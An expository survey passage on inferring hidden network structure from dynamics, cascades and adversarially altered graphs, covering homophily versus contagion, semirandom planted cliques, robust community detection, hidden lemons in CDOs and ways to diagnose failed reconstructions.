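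Structure learning usually assumes that each snapshot of the system is a random draw from the Markov random field. The system's state becomes such a draw if the process runs for long enough, but with strong influence this can take far longer than anyone could watch. *Bypassing the Noisy Parity Barrier* points out that for some fields no fast process can produce such snapshots, unless randomised algorithms can solve every NP problem quickly. A recording of the system as it changes is therefore often more realistic data.

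It is also easier to learn from. The paper proves that if each member has a bounded number of neighbours, about $n\log n$ recorded updates, or about $\log n$ per member, are enough to recover the graph in time about $n^2\log n$. The order of the field affects the constants but not the exponent. For the lamp and 1,000 switches, ignoring constants, $n^2\log n$ is about 7 million steps, compared with about $n^{11}$, or $10^{33}$, for Klivans and Meka's method for snapshots.

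### Comparing before and after

The algorithm tests each pair of members separately. To find out whether Bob influences Ann, it looks for short windows in which Ann updates twice, then Bob once, then Ann twice more. If none of Ann's other neighbours updates during the window, only Bob's new state can have changed her probabilities. Let $p$ be her probability of redrawing to $+1$ before Bob's update and $p'$ the same probability afterwards.

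With pairwise influence, Bob's move from $-1$ to $+1$ always pushes Ann in the same direction, so the observer can average her response over many windows. Guy Bresler, David Gamarnik and Devavrat Shah had already used this idea for the Ising model. With joint influence, the direction depends on other members. Flipping one of the ten switches makes the lamp more likely to be on in half of all cases and less likely in the other half, so the average response is zero. The algorithm therefore estimates the average of $(p-p')^2$, whose terms can't cancel because they are never negative.

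This is why Ann has to update twice on each side. Record her state as 1 for $+1$ and 0 for $-1$. Squaring a single record changes nothing, since $1^2=1$ and $0^2=0$, so it can't provide an estimate of $p^2$. But the product of two independent records averages $p^2$. If $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are her records before Bob's update and $Y_1'$ and $Y_2'$ are those after it, then

$$Z=Y_1Y_2-2Y_1Y_1'+Y_1'Y_2'$$

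averages $(p-p')^2$. The middle term uses $Y_1$ because Bob's new state may depend on $Y_2$, which is Ann's state when he updates. By then, her earlier state has gone.

Suppose Ann is the lamp, which matches the product of the switches 90% of the time, and Bob is one of the ten switches. In this model the switches also respond to the lamp, and once the system has settled, Bob's update changes his state 18% of the time. Each change moves $p$ from 0.9 to 0.1 or back, so $Z$ averages $0.18\times0.64$, about 0.115. For a switch with no effect, $Z$ averages zero. In a system of 1,000 members, roughly 5,000 undisturbed windows per pair would be enough to tell the two cases apart reliably.

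Finding undisturbed windows takes the longest. The observer doesn't know who Ann's other neighbours are, so the algorithm uses windows so short that these neighbours rarely update during one. Such short windows also make the required sequence rare. If the window is a tenth of the average time between one member's updates, the sequence begins at about one in 250,000 of Ann's updates. Even when the sequence occurs, one of the other nine switches interferes about half the time.

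The guarantee is far more demanding. For a system of 1,000 members in which only three influence one another, jointly and with strength 1, the theorem's formulas require about $5\times10^{45}$ updates per member for a 99% chance of success. The paper calls its bounds pessimistic, and in its experiments the algorithm recovered noisy parity systems of moderate size in reasonable time. Klivans and Meka's algorithm, which used snapshots of the same systems, failed to recover them even approximately.

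### What the observer has to see

The test requires the time of every update each member makes, including updates that change nothing. A shop's website can log a visit that ends without a purchase, and an AI agent's log could include the moments when it reconsidered an answer, but most systems don't record such updates.

The observer doesn't have to see every member. If one of the ten switches is hidden, no number of snapshots can reveal the links among the lamp and the other nine, but the before-and-after test still works on every pair of visible members, because the hidden switch will probably keep its state throughout a short window. *Bypassing the Noisy Parity Barrier* proves that the algorithm recovers all the links among the visible members, though not their links to hidden ones.

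Short windows also prevent false links. If Bob influences Ann only through a hidden member, Carol, his change can't affect Ann until Carol updates. But if Carol reacted to Bob almost instantly, Bob would seem to influence Ann directly.

Gaitonde, Moitra and Mossel (2025), in *Better Models and Algorithms for Learning Ising Models from Dynamics*, removed the need to see unchanged updates when influence is pairwise. Without those updates, a member who stays at $+1$ may have redrawn the same state or may not have updated at all. The new algorithm uses only visible flips and compares how often two short sequences occur:

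- Ann flips and flips back, then Bob flips and flips back.
- Bob flips, Ann flips and flips back, then Bob flips back.

If Ann and Bob have no link, the sequences are about equally likely. If they are linked, Bob's state affects the probability of Ann's round trip, which is proportional to $p(1-p)$. If Ann has three neighbours, including Bob, each with influence 0.5 and state $+1$, then $p$ is 0.95 and $p(1-p)$ is about 0.05. After Bob flips to $-1$, $p$ is 0.73 and $p(1-p)$ is about 0.20, so the round trip is about four times as likely.

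The comparison fails if Bob is Ann's only neighbour and neither has a leaning, because his flip changes $p$ from 0.73 to 0.27 but not $p(1-p)$. The algorithm finds such isolated pairs from their correlation over time. This is reliable because a pair with no other links settles quickly. For a fixed number of neighbours, the whole procedure still needs about $\log n$ updates per member and time $n^2\log n$.

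### States that vary continuously

In a Gaussian graphical model, each member's state is a number, such as the strength of an opinion. When a member updates, its new state is a weighted combination of its neighbours' states plus fresh random noise. One way to learn the links is to take well-separated snapshots after the system reaches equilibrium, but reaching equilibrium can take arbitrarily long.

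Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Gaussian Graphical Models from a Glauber Trajectory Without Mixing*, gave a polynomial-time algorithm that doesn't need to wait for the system to mix. It uses on the order of $d^3\log n/\alpha^5$ updates per member, where $d$ is the largest number of neighbours and $\alpha$ is the normalised strength of the weakest link. They also proved that every method needs at least on the order of $\log n/\alpha^2$. Halving the strength of the weakest link multiplies the number of updates their algorithm uses by 32, but the lower bound only by 4. They consider the algorithm impractical because of its large constants.

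Much of the extra observation is needed because the observer doesn't know which windows are undisturbed. *Mixing-Free and Signal-Optimal Learning of Gaussian Graphical Models from Glauber Dynamics* (Tirukkonda and Dasarathy, 2026) addresses this by trying candidate sets of neighbours. For each set, the observer knows which updates would disturb a window and can avoid them. This reduces the requirement to on the order of $d^4/\alpha^2$ updates per member, up to logarithmic factors, and a regression-based version needs only $d^2/\alpha^2$.

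These algorithms search through sets of up to $d$ members, so the exponent in their running time grows with $d$. The polynomial-time algorithm of Shen and colleagues avoids that growth but needs more data when links are weak. Neither paper shows whether one algorithm could avoid that growth without needing the extra data, so there may be a computational-statistical gap here.

### Learning from who adopts when

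Some changes are irreversible. A person can hear a rumour for the first time only once, so a single rumour gives the observer at most one adoption time per person. Recovering the network takes many such cascades, for example many news stories spreading among the same people.

*Finding the Graph of Epidemic Cascades* (Netrapalli and Sanghavi, 2012) studies cascades that start with a few random people and move in steps. Someone who adopts a rumour has one chance, at the next step, to pass it to each contact. Suppose Carol adopts it at step 3, Bob at step 4 and Ann at step 5. Bob may have told Ann, but Carol can't have, because her only chance was at step 4. Ann's failure to adopt the rumour at that step is evidence against a link from Carol.

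Their algorithm finds the transmission probabilities that best fit this evidence. It can do this separately for each person, and the problem becomes convex, so it can be solved quickly, if the algorithm works with $-\log(1-p)$ instead of the transmission probability $p$. If $d$ people can influence Ann, the algorithm finds them once she has adopted about $d^2\log n$ times. When the network is a tree, a simpler method needs about $d\log n$ adoptions, and no method can improve on that by more than a constant factor. If only 1% of people start each cascade, Ann may adopt in little more than 1% of cascades, so the number of cascades needed could be nearly 100 times the number of adoptions. The analysis also assumes that the transmission probabilities into each person add up to less than 1, which makes cascades die out near where they started.

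In *Trace Complexity of Network Inference* (2013), Abrahao, Chierichetti and colleagues model cascades that each start from one random person and spread across links after random delays. The first two adopters must share a link, but the third could have heard from either of them. The First-Edge algorithm therefore records only the link between the first two and ignores everyone else. If every link transmits, it recovers the whole network from about $n\Delta\log n$ cascades, where $n$ is the number of people and $\Delta$ is the largest number of neighbours anyone has. For 1,000 people with up to 10 neighbours each, this is on the order of 70,000 cascades.

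No algorithm can do much better on every network. In a group where everyone is linked except one pair, the order of adoption is almost random, so the missing link is very hard to detect. Abrahao and colleagues prove that the worst case requires on the order of $n\Delta/\log^2\Delta$ cascades. A very fast algorithm already comes close to this limit, so the obstacle here is a shortage of data.

Later adopters are more informative in sparser networks. About $\log n$ cascades are enough for a tree. If every cascade reaches everyone, $\log n$ times a fixed power of $\Delta$ is enough for any network. About $n$ cascades are enough to estimate only the distribution of how many neighbours people have. The delay before the second adoption helps because it tends to be shorter when the first adopter has many neighbours.

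### What timing cannot settle

These cascade models assume that every adoption after the start comes through a link. But people also adopt things on their own, and similar people may do so at similar times. An algorithm built on the models would then report influence between people who merely resemble each other.

Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, ask why Ian might jump off a bridge after his friend Joey does. Joey's example may have inspired him, or they may have become friends through a shared love of roller coasters, because both are thrill-seekers. Knowing that Joey jumped first doesn't show which explanation is right. Even without any influence, Joey's jump would predict Ian's, because it suggests that Joey is a thrill-seeker, which makes it more likely that Ian is one too.

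Suppose that half of all people are enthusiasts, who buy a new gadget with probability 30% in any month, while everyone else buys it with probability 2%. Nobody influences anybody, but 90% of friendships are between people of the same type. Consider someone who didn't buy the gadget in the first month. Their chance of buying it in the second month is 24% if a given friend bought it in the first and 12% if that friend didn't, so the friend's purchase appears to double the chance.

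A different mixture of similarity and influence could produce the same two percentages, and more data would only make the percentages more precise. Shalizi and Thomas prove that, without strong further assumptions, even complete observational data can't separate influence from hidden similarity. Exhaustive search wouldn't help either, because the data don't contain the information needed to tell them apart.

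A well-known attempt to get around this uses one-sided friendships. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, influence should flow mainly from Joey to Ian, whereas similarity might seem to work equally in both directions. Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler used this argument in their study of obesity. Shalizi and Thomas simulated 400 people who had a hidden trait, didn't influence each other, and preferred to name friends with middling values of the trait. In about 77% of 5,000 simulations, the asymmetry still pointed in the direction that real influence would produce.

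This is consistent with the theorem that the before-and-after test works even with hidden members, because the assumptions differ. In Glauber dynamics, a fixed hidden trait is part of Ann's own leaning, which is the same before and after Bob's update, so it cancels out in the comparison. Shalizi and Thomas allow a trait's effect to change over time. If news reports often reached Bob shortly before they reached Ann, Bob would change first and Ann soon after, and the test would wrongly indicate that Bob had influenced Ann.

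When adoption is one-way, the observer can't repeatedly compare the same person before and after adopting, and has to compare different people instead. *Causal Peer Effect Analysis with Irreversible Decisions* (2025) finds that the order of adoption identifies influence in a large network only if no unobserved factor affects both people in a pair. *Statistical Tests for Contagion in Observational Social Network Studies* (2012) proposes tests of whether fixed hidden traits alone could explain the data. The tests correctly found no evidence of influence in an example by Shalizi and Thomas that contains none.

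Similarity between people can account for much of what looks like influence. *Evidence for complex contagion models of social contagion from observational data* reports that Sinan Aral and colleagues found similarity could explain at least half of the adoptions of one app. In *Multidimensional diffusion processes in dynamic online networks*, Easley, Patacchini and Rojas (2020) matched people by preferences inferred from their earlier adoptions, which significantly reduced the estimate of influence.

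If the friendships are visible, the observer may be able to estimate the hidden traits from them. Shalizi and McFowland (2016), in *Estimating Causal Peer Influence in Homophilous Social Networks by Inferring Latent Locations*, prove that this works when the network follows a stochastic block model and people's communities capture every trait that affects their friendships. Any other lasting trait that affects behaviour must also be unrelated to a person's place in the network. In the gadget example, the observer would sort people into the two types and then compare people within each type, where a friend's purchase makes no difference. The proof relies on networks dense enough for a fast algorithm to label everyone correctly. Labelling everyone correctly is impossible when people have only a handful of links each.

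Another approach is to ask how strong the effect of hidden similarity would have to be to overturn a finding of influence. *Sensitivity Bounds and Conservative Inference for Contagion under Latent Homophily* (Clark, 2026) applies this approach to votes on a bank rescue in the US House of Representatives. The House rejected the rescue in September 2008 and passed an amended version four days later, after 58 members switched from no to yes. The votes suggest that connected legislators influenced one another. That conclusion holds if hidden similarity has a mild effect, but not if the effect is moderate or strong.

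### Intervening

An experiment can separate influence from similarity. If the observer gives the gadget to randomly chosen people, whether Joey receives one doesn't depend on his type. Without influence, Ian's chance of buying one that month is 16% either way, so any difference is evidence that Joey's gadget affected him. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment of this kind, in which a randomised online message urging people to vote in the 2012 US presidential election increased voting significantly.

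Such experiments need many people when the effect is small. If Joey's gadget raised Ian's chance of buying from 16% to 18%, the observer would need about 5,500 pairs of friends in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. Some experiments are impossible or unethical, such as randomly assigning obesity or pushing Joey off a bridge.

Finding out who influences whom takes more trials than measuring average influence. Suppose each link is strong enough that changing one member's state moves the other's probability of choosing $+1$ from 27% to 73%. The observer sets one member's state at random, records everyone else's next update, and repeats. To avoid errors across all pairs in a group of 1,000, the observer needs about 600 trials for each member, or 600,000 in total.

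Setting everyone's state at random in every trial would reduce the total to about 600, because each trial would test all the links at once. But this works only if each member has a visible effect on its own. With the lamp, randomising all the switches would recreate sparse parity with noise, so the observer would have to go back to changing one switch at a time.

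## When the network is not random or its members choose their links

The thresholds for cliques and communities are derived for networks in which every link outside the hidden structure is random. In real networks people choose their links, and some of them may want to mislead an observer. Semirandom models allow for this by making some links random and letting an adversary who knows the hidden structure choose the rest. Moitra, Perry and Wein (2015), in *How Robust are Reconstruction Thresholds for Community Detection?*, trace the idea to a 1995 paper by Avrim Blum and Joel Spencer. They point out that random networks have very regular features, such as predictable eigenvalues, that real networks lack. An algorithm that relies on these features may reach the threshold in the random model and still fail on real data.

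### An adversary outside the clique

In the semirandom planted clique problem, any $k$ people can form the clique. Each member shares a link with each outsider with probability 1/2. An adversary sees these links and then chooses all the links among the outsiders.

Suppose that 10,000 people in a network of a million form a clique. In the random model, each member would have about 5,000 extra links, which would reveal the clique. But the adversary can choose 40,000 outsiders as decoys and raise the share of linked pairs among them from 50% to 75%. Each decoy gains about 10,000 links, so the people with the most links are now all outsiders. Eigenvector methods also fail, because equal weights on the decoys give a total about twice as large as equal weights on the clique, and the leading eigenvector therefore puts most of its weight on the decoys. The adversary has changed only 0.04% of all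 pairs, and the decoys contain no large clique.

The adversary can also create more cliques that look exactly like the planted one. As *Algorithms approaching the threshold for semi-random planted clique* (2022) explains, no method could then identify the planted one. The goal is instead to produce a short list of cliques that includes it, which computer scientists call list-decoding. The network has room for $n/k$ separate cliques, or 100 in this example, so the list sometimes has to be that long. An observer who also knows one randomly chosen member of the planted clique can pick out that clique.

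This adversary raises the statistical threshold. *Semirandom Planted Clique and the Restricted Isometry Property* (Błasiok, Buhai and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof by Jacob Steinhardt that for cliques of smaller order than $\sqrt n$, no procedure can reliably produce a list of about $n/k$ cliques that includes the planted one. In the random model, a clique slightly larger than $2\log_2 n$ was enough for recovery. The paper also gives a fast algorithm for cliques of order $\sqrt n\log^2 n$, which nearly closes the gap. The gap narrows because the adversary makes cases that were hard in the random model impossible, while fast algorithms still can't find cliques much smaller than $\sqrt n$.

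Their algorithm builds on comparing two people's links. Each person gets a list with $+1$ for everyone they share a link with and $-1$ for everyone else. For two clique members, multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the products gives about 10,000, because the lists agree on the whole clique. The members' links to outsiders add only chance variation of about 1,000. The observer could therefore pick a random person and collect everyone whose list is similar enough.

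The adversary can defeat this simple version by making an outsider's links imitate those of many members at once. Leaving out constant factors, one outsider can imitate about $n^2/k^2$ members, which is all 10,000 of them here. Błasiok and colleagues instead compare each person with a pair of people, after multiplying the pair's two lists together. The clique contains about 50 million pairs, but an outsider can imitate only about 10,000 of them. For a random pair of members, about 200 of the million outsiders will pass the comparison, along with the whole clique. The observer can then remove those outsiders by checking who has links to nearly everyone else who passed.

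Larger combinations extend the method to smaller cliques. The full algorithm takes time $n^{\omega+0.5}$, or $n^{2.75}$ with the new matrix multiplication exponent of $9/4$. Guruswami and Wang (2025), in *Semirandom Planted Clique via 1-norm Isometry Property*, reduced the required clique size to order $\sqrt{n\log n}$ with a sharper analysis inspired by work on error-correcting codes. For a million people, this lowers the size from about 190,000 members to 3,700, using natural logarithms and ignoring constants.

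### Deletions that look helpful

A stronger adversary can also delete links between members and outsiders. This makes the clique stand apart, but it can cause the method of picking the people with the most links to fail. If each of the 10,000 members loses 6,000 links to outsiders, members end up with fewer links than average, and the method finds none of them. According to *Improved Certificates for Independence Number in Semirandom Hypergraphs* (2026), changes that seem to help the observer can also break the standard eigenvector algorithm.

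Some slower algorithms tolerate these deletions for cliques of size $n^{1/2+\varepsilon}$, in time $n^{O(1/\varepsilon)}$, but the faster method of Błasiok and colleagues does not. Extending it to handle them would require an efficient way to certify a property of random matrices, and low-degree bounds suggest that none exists for cliques near $\sqrt n$. This raises the possibility that deletions increase the computational threshold.

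Deletions can make a sparse hidden pattern impossible to detect. Suppose the pattern links everyone in a network of a million people to 20 particular members. Counting links would normally detect it, because it adds about 5 million, 14 times the chance variation in the total. However, a large random network almost certainly contains patterns of the same shape by accident. If the adversary may delete every link outside one such pattern, a network with a planted pattern can be made to look identical to one without. Elimelech and Huleihel (2025), in *Robust Detection of Planted Subgraphs in Semi-Random Models*, prove a general result of this kind for sufficiently sparse patterns. Dense patterns such as cliques remain detectable in principle at essentially the same sizes as without deletions. Their fast test, based on convex optimisation, detects cliques of order $\sqrt n$ despite the deletions.

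### When only the clique's position is random

*How to hide a clique?* (2020) lets the adversary choose only where to put the clique in an otherwise random network. Versions of the known algorithms still work for some parameter settings, but for others the problem becomes NP-hard.

Agrimonti, Bressan and d'Orsi (2025), in *On Finding Randomly Planted Cliques in Arbitrary Graphs*, study the reverse case. The original network can have any structure as long as nobody in it has links to nearly everyone, and a clique is planted on randomly chosen people who make up a fixed share $c$ of the population.

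When the clique is placed at random, each member gains links to about a share $c$ of the people they had no link to, and so moves ahead of others who started with similar numbers of links. The algorithm ranks everyone by number of links and examines the top person, the top two, the top three and so on. In at least one of these groups, clique members are a clear majority. The algorithm then repeatedly removes two people who have no link to each other. Each removal takes out at most one clique member, so the outsiders run out first. The people who remain are all linked to one another, so they form a clique, though not necessarily the planted one.

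A refined version of the algorithm takes almost linear time and finds a clique that contains a fixed share of the population. In arbitrary networks, where placement is not random, finding such a clique is NP-hard even when the largest clique contains nearly half the population, if the Unique Games Conjecture is true.

But the guaranteed share can be extremely small. If the planted clique contains half the population and nobody originally had links to more than half, the theorem guarantees a clique of only about three people per billion, which means it guarantees nothing for a network of a million. Agrimonti and colleagues also construct networks, with some people linked to nearly everyone, in which the ranking by links gives almost no information about the clique.

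### Helpful changes that hide communities

An exhaustive search that finds a single hidden group will still find it after helpful changes to the network. *Recovery of Planted Subgraphs* (2026) proves this for any hidden shape that fits the original data better than every alternative. Adding links inside the shape improves its fit at least as much as any alternative's, and removing links outside it can only lower the alternatives' fit.

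Near the Kesten–Stigum threshold, where recovery can only be partly accurate, communities have no such protection. Suppose there are two communities with $a=5$ and $b=1$, and Bob's only links are to Ann and Carol. Ann and Carol belong to the same community 72% of the time. This total includes the 69% of cases where Bob belongs to it too and the 3% where he belongs to the other one. Moitra and colleagues' adversary deletes both of Bob's links in the 3% of cases where he is the odd one out.

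Each deletion removes a link between communities, which ought to make them easier to separate, but it also breaks a path, like the one through Bob, between two people in the same community. Among the paths of this kind that survive, the two ends share a community only 71% of the time, so the observer has fewer paths and each is weaker evidence. Moitra and colleagues prove that for any average number of links above one, there are networks above the threshold in which these deletions make weak recovery impossible, even if the observer has unlimited time and knows the adversary's rule.

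A method based on semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation, still works in polynomial time whatever helpful changes the adversary makes, provided the signal exceeds the threshold by a large enough constant factor.

The result also gives a reason to prefer some methods that look worse in the random model. On a tree, adding up the labels of distant people works down to the Kesten–Stigum threshold. But an adversary who controls everything beyond the first change of community can easily swing the total, because with $a=5$ and $b=1$ about 97% of the people 20 steps from the centre lie beyond such a change. Taking a majority vote at every step towards the centre needs a stronger signal but can withstand this adversary.

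### Fake accounts and other corrupted members

A hostile user who owns a fake account can choose all of its links, and a contaminated sample can have the same effect on a biological network. *Robust recovery for stochastic block models* (2021) examines whether the threshold still holds when an adversary may alter a vanishing share of the links in any way. It does, and it also holds under greater corruption. In *Reaching Kesten-Stigum Threshold in the Stochastic Block Model under Node Corruptions*, Ding, d'Orsi and colleagues (2023) gave a polynomial-time algorithm that achieves weak recovery at the same threshold even when the adversary rewrites all the links of a small fixed share of the population.

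Until November 2026, no known fast algorithm combined this robustness with the best possible accuracy at every signal level above the threshold. *Optimal Robust Community Detection* gives one for two communities, and it runs in nearly linear time. The algorithm uses semidefinite programming to estimate the second eigenvector of the non-backtracking matrix despite the altered links, then starts belief propagation from that estimate.

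The starting point doesn't have to be accurate. On a tree, the best achievable accuracy at the centre is the same whether the distant labels are exact or very noisy, as long as they carry some information and the tree is deep enough. The paper also proves that without corruption, belief propagation started from the exact eigenvector achieves optimal accuracy, which had been an open problem. The share of altered links that the algorithm tolerates depends on the signal and the desired accuracy, and the main theorem establishes only that this share is above zero.

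With more communities, the previous guarantee of optimal error rates despite corrupted members required an extremely strong signal. For five communities, it required at least $10^{71}$ links per person, ignoring constants. *Rate-optimal community detection near the KS threshold via node-robust algorithms* (Ding, Hua and colleagues, 2025) reduced the requirement to within a factor of about $\log q$ of the Kesten–Stigum threshold, where $q$ is the number of communities. Its guarantee requires the corrupted share to be no larger than roughly the optimal error rate.

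### Hidden choices in financial products

*Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) applies the hidden-group problem to a market where sellers know more than buyers. A seller has many kinds of loans, and only the seller knows which are worthless. Economists call the worthless ones lemons, after George Akerlof's analysis of used cars. Buyers who fear lemons offer less, which drives away sellers with good assets.

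Collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) are supposed to reduce this problem. A CDO pools many loans and divides the payments into layers called tranches. The senior tranche is paid first, and the seller keeps the riskier junior one. A few lemons hardly affect the senior tranche, so its buyers need not worry much about what the seller knows. Peter DeMarzo showed that this works well for a single pool, but Arora and colleagues consider a seller who creates many pools.

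In their model, the seller has $N$ classes of assets, of which up to $2n$ are lemons. A good class pays 1/2 on average and a lemon class pays nothing. The seller creates $M$ products, each containing $D$ assets from different classes. Everyone can see which classes each product uses, so the portfolio is a public network linking products to classes.

If the seller distributes the assets at random, the lemons spread thinly and few products fail. A seller who concentrates them in some of the products makes those products much more likely to fail. The lemon classes and the affected products then form an unusually dense group in the network. The table gives the expected loss from $2n$ lemon classes, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors:

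| Product | Random pooling | Concentrated lemons |
|---|---|---|
| Assets sold without pooling | $n$ | $n$ |
| CDO that pays all or nothing | $nN/(M\sqrt D)$ | $n\sqrt{N/M}$ |
| CDO whose senior tranche absorbs losses gradually | $nN/(MD)$ | $n\sqrt{N/(MD)}$ |
| All-or-nothing CDO built from other all-or-nothing CDOs | close to 0 | $N/4$ |

Suppose there are 10,000 classes and 1,000 products of 1,000 assets each, with $n=1{,}000$. The portfolio would be worth about 5,000 without lemons, and selling the assets separately would lose 1,000. All-or-nothing products lose about 320 with random pooling. With concentrated lemons they lose about 3,200, which is more than the lemons would have been worth as good assets. Gradual products lose only about 10 and 100 in the same two cases, so the most alarming results depend on all-or-nothing payment. Arora and colleagues reply that even gradual products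 can behave this way in practice, because a small loss may trigger a credit downgrade and a collapse in price.

A buyer with unlimited time could check every possible group of classes and refuse any portfolio that contains a suspiciously dense group. The argument that real buyers cannot do this assumes that, within a certain range of sizes and densities, no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish a random network of this kind from one with a planted dense group. This assumption was consistent with the best algorithms known at the time, and cryptographers had proposed a similar one as a basis for encryption.

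Honest sellers also lose money, because buyers who can't check a portfolio have to assume the worst. In a worked example, a seller with an average number of lemons loses about 6% of the portfolio's face value by selling without CDOs. CDOs reduce the loss to about 2% if buyers can check them, but increase it to 8.5% if they can't.

### Objections and remedies

One objection was that computers often solve NP-hard problems in practice. Healthy Algorithms' *Dense-Subset Break-the-Bank Challenge*, a blog post on the paper, replies that the assumption concerns typical cases, not the worst case. That answers the objection, but the argument still depends on this assumption, which is unproved.

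A more serious question is how well the model fits real markets. Its results describe what happens as portfolios grow, which Arora and colleagues acknowledge makes them hard to compare with actual products. Real sellers aim for diversified pools instead of random ones. Zuckerman (2010) adds in *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives* that the model requires each asset to support several products, which is unusual for mortgages but common for credit default swaps, a form of insurance against default. The model can still cover mortgages if each vertex stands for a class of similar loans.

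Nobody has shown how much money, if any, buyers have lost in this way. Trading records were not public, and under some assumptions the dense group would be hard to find even after the defaults. In the simplest version of the model, buyers could identify the lemons afterwards because every asset in those classes defaults, but this is much harder if good and bad classes have overlapping default rates.

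Zuckerman proposes taking the choice of network away from the seller. Checking an arbitrary network for dense groups may be infeasible, but mathematicians can construct networks, called expander graphs, that provably have none. In an expander graph, any small set of asset classes is spread over nearly as many different products as possible. The seller can still decide which asset goes in which position, but no arrangement can concentrate many lemons in the same few products. Buyers only have to check that the seller used the prescribed network, which is easy.

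Random pooling based on a public source, such as a cryptographic function of the current time, would protect buyers less, because the seller could try many times and keep the most profitable result. Zuckerman's guarantee also holds when a common factor, such as the state of the economy, affects every asset. It does not remove the ordinary loss from lemons in the portfolio, and it requires each asset to appear in relatively few products. A regulator could impose the design, or sellers could adopt it to attract buyers.

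## Checking a reconstruction and finding out why it failed

When a search misses a structure or returns the wrong one, there may be too little data, the algorithm may be too weak, the model may be wrong, or the structure may be unidentifiable, meaning that a different structure would produce the same data. A few tests, run from least to most demanding, can usually narrow down the cause.

### Planting a structure of the suspected size

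The observer plants a known structure of the suspected size and strength in simulated data, then runs the same method on it. If the method finds none of 20 planted structures, its success rate is probably below 14%, so its failure on the real data is little evidence that the structure is absent. If it finds all 20 but fails on the real data, the real structure is absent or weaker than expected, or the model used for the simulation is wrong.

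The simulation has to resemble the real network. To test for a clique, the observer can add one to the real network by choosing people at random and linking every pair of them. For communities, *The Artificial Benchmark for Community Detection with Outliers and Overlapping Communities (ABCD+$o^2$)* (2025) generates networks in which some people belong to several communities and others to none. In its tests of four algorithms, increasing the overlap between communities hurt performance far more than increasing the number of random links. A method that works on separate communities may therefore fail on overlapping ones of the same size.

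This test should compare an algorithm's accuracy with the best that any method could achieve at that signal strength, as Decelle and colleagues recommend, rather than with perfect recovery. *Bayesian stochastic blockmodeling* (2017) notes that many systematic comparisons of algorithms ignored these limits on accuracy.

### Adding data

If accuracy rises as data are added, the original failure was at least partly due to a lack of data. But the new data must strengthen the signal, and adding people to a sparse network doesn't do that if they have the same number of links as everyone else. In Ghandali's simulations with two communities and $d\lambda^2=1.2$, a spectral method labelled 66–68% of people correctly whether the network had 12,500 people or 200,000.

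More links per person help, because $d\lambda^2$ is proportional to $d$. With $a=4$ and $b=1$, $d\lambda^2$ is 0.9 and recovery is impossible. If the links are messages, and watching for twice as long reveals twice as many linked pairs in the same proportions, $d\lambda^2$ rises to 1.8. In Ghandali's simulations, belief propagation labelled 64% of people correctly at $d\lambda^2=1.1$, 80% at 1.5 and 90% at 2.0.

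If a hidden clique makes up a fixed share of the population, sampling more people is enough for a fast algorithm to find it. The sampled part of the clique grows in proportion to the number of people sampled, while the size that fast algorithms need grows only like the square root of that number.

Accuracy that stays flat as observations are added is harder to interpret, because it can have two causes. If influence and hidden similarity produce the same data, no number of observations can separate them. In sparse parity with noise, the data may already be sufficient, but every known method still needs a very long search, even with more data.

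### Starting from the right answer

In simulated data, the observer knows the right answer and can compare its score with the score of the search's result. In the example with 200 snapshots, the right ten switches match the lamp about 180 times. If the search returned a set that matches only 120 times, the data contain the answer and the search missed it. If an explanation based on influence and another based on similarity score the same, a better search won't help choose between them.

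If an algorithm improves an answer step by step, the observer can run it twice, once from the planted answer and once from a random one. Decelle and colleagues did this with belief propagation on networks of 100,000 people in five communities, where nobody had links within their own community. They scored each result by its free energy, where lower is better. Free energy reflects both how well a labelling fits the network and how many similar labellings fit equally well.

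| Average links per person | From random messages | From the true labels | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 12.84 | No information | No information | Impossible |
| 12.84 to 13.23 | No information | Stays near the truth, but with a worse score than no information | Impossible |
| 13.23 to 16 | No information | Stays near the truth, with a better score | Hard |
| Above 16 | Finds the communities | Finds the communities | Easy |

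The observer has to compare scores as well as end points because, in the range covered by the second row, a huge number of unrelated labellings fit as well as the true one. The algorithm would stay near any of them if it started there, so staying near the true labelling doesn't distinguish it from the others.

Ghandali ran a similar experiment with 50,000 people in five communities, who linked mostly to people outside their own community. It also included Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly redraws each person's label based on everyone else's current labels. The table shows the percentage of people labelled correctly, where guessing gives 20%. The Gibbs results are after 2,000 rounds.

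| $d\lambda^2$ | Belief propagation, random start | Belief propagation, true start | Gibbs, random start | Gibbs, true start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 21 | 22 | 21 | 56 |
| 0.88 | 22 | 82 | 21 | 81 |
| 0.95 | 24 | 91 | 21 | 90 |
| 1.00 | 93 | 93 | 21 | 93 |
| 1.50 | 99 | 99 | 22 | 99 |
| 3.00 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

At 0.95, both algorithms stay near the true labels when started there, but neither reaches them from the other start. Gibbs sampling behaves the same way at 1.50 and is still at chance after 30,000 rounds, although the task is easy there, since belief propagation solves it in about 50. A difference between the two starts therefore shows a barrier for the algorithm being run. The observer should suspect the hard region only if the other known fast algorithms fail too.

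The 56% at 0.80 is also misleading because Gibbs sampling was still drifting away from the true labels when the count was taken. A longer run would have ended near chance.

With real data the observer doesn't know the right answer, so they have to run this test on networks simulated with estimated parameters. Those estimates can make recovery look possible when it isn't. Ghandali estimated the signal in networks where the true $d\lambda^2$ was 0.4, 0.7 or 0.9, starting from an optimistic guess. Every estimate ended between 1.06 and 1.09, just inside the range where recovery is possible. An estimate slightly above the threshold is therefore weak evidence of communities, and the simulations should cover a range of signal strengths.

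### Testing the model

A wrong answer can score better than the right one by chance when there is little data, even if the model is correct. Ghandali checked all 5,775 ways to divide 12 people into three equal groups, in simulated networks with $d\lambda^2=1.44$. In 28% of the networks, the most likely division was not the true one. If wrong answers also score better in simulations, the observer needs more data, but if they do so only on the real data, the model is probably wrong.

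The standard example is a karate club studied by the anthropologist Wayne Zachary. Its 34 members had 78 friendships, and it split into two factions during a dispute. Decelle and colleagues found two good divisions of the network. One matches the factions. The other scores better and separates a few well-connected leaders from everyone else.

The second division fits the ordinary block model better because the model assumes that members of the same community have similar numbers of links. *Stochastic blockmodels and community structure in networks* (2010) shows that this assumption can produce badly wrong answers on real networks, and adds a parameter for how well connected each person is. With this degree correction, the division of the club into its factions fits better.

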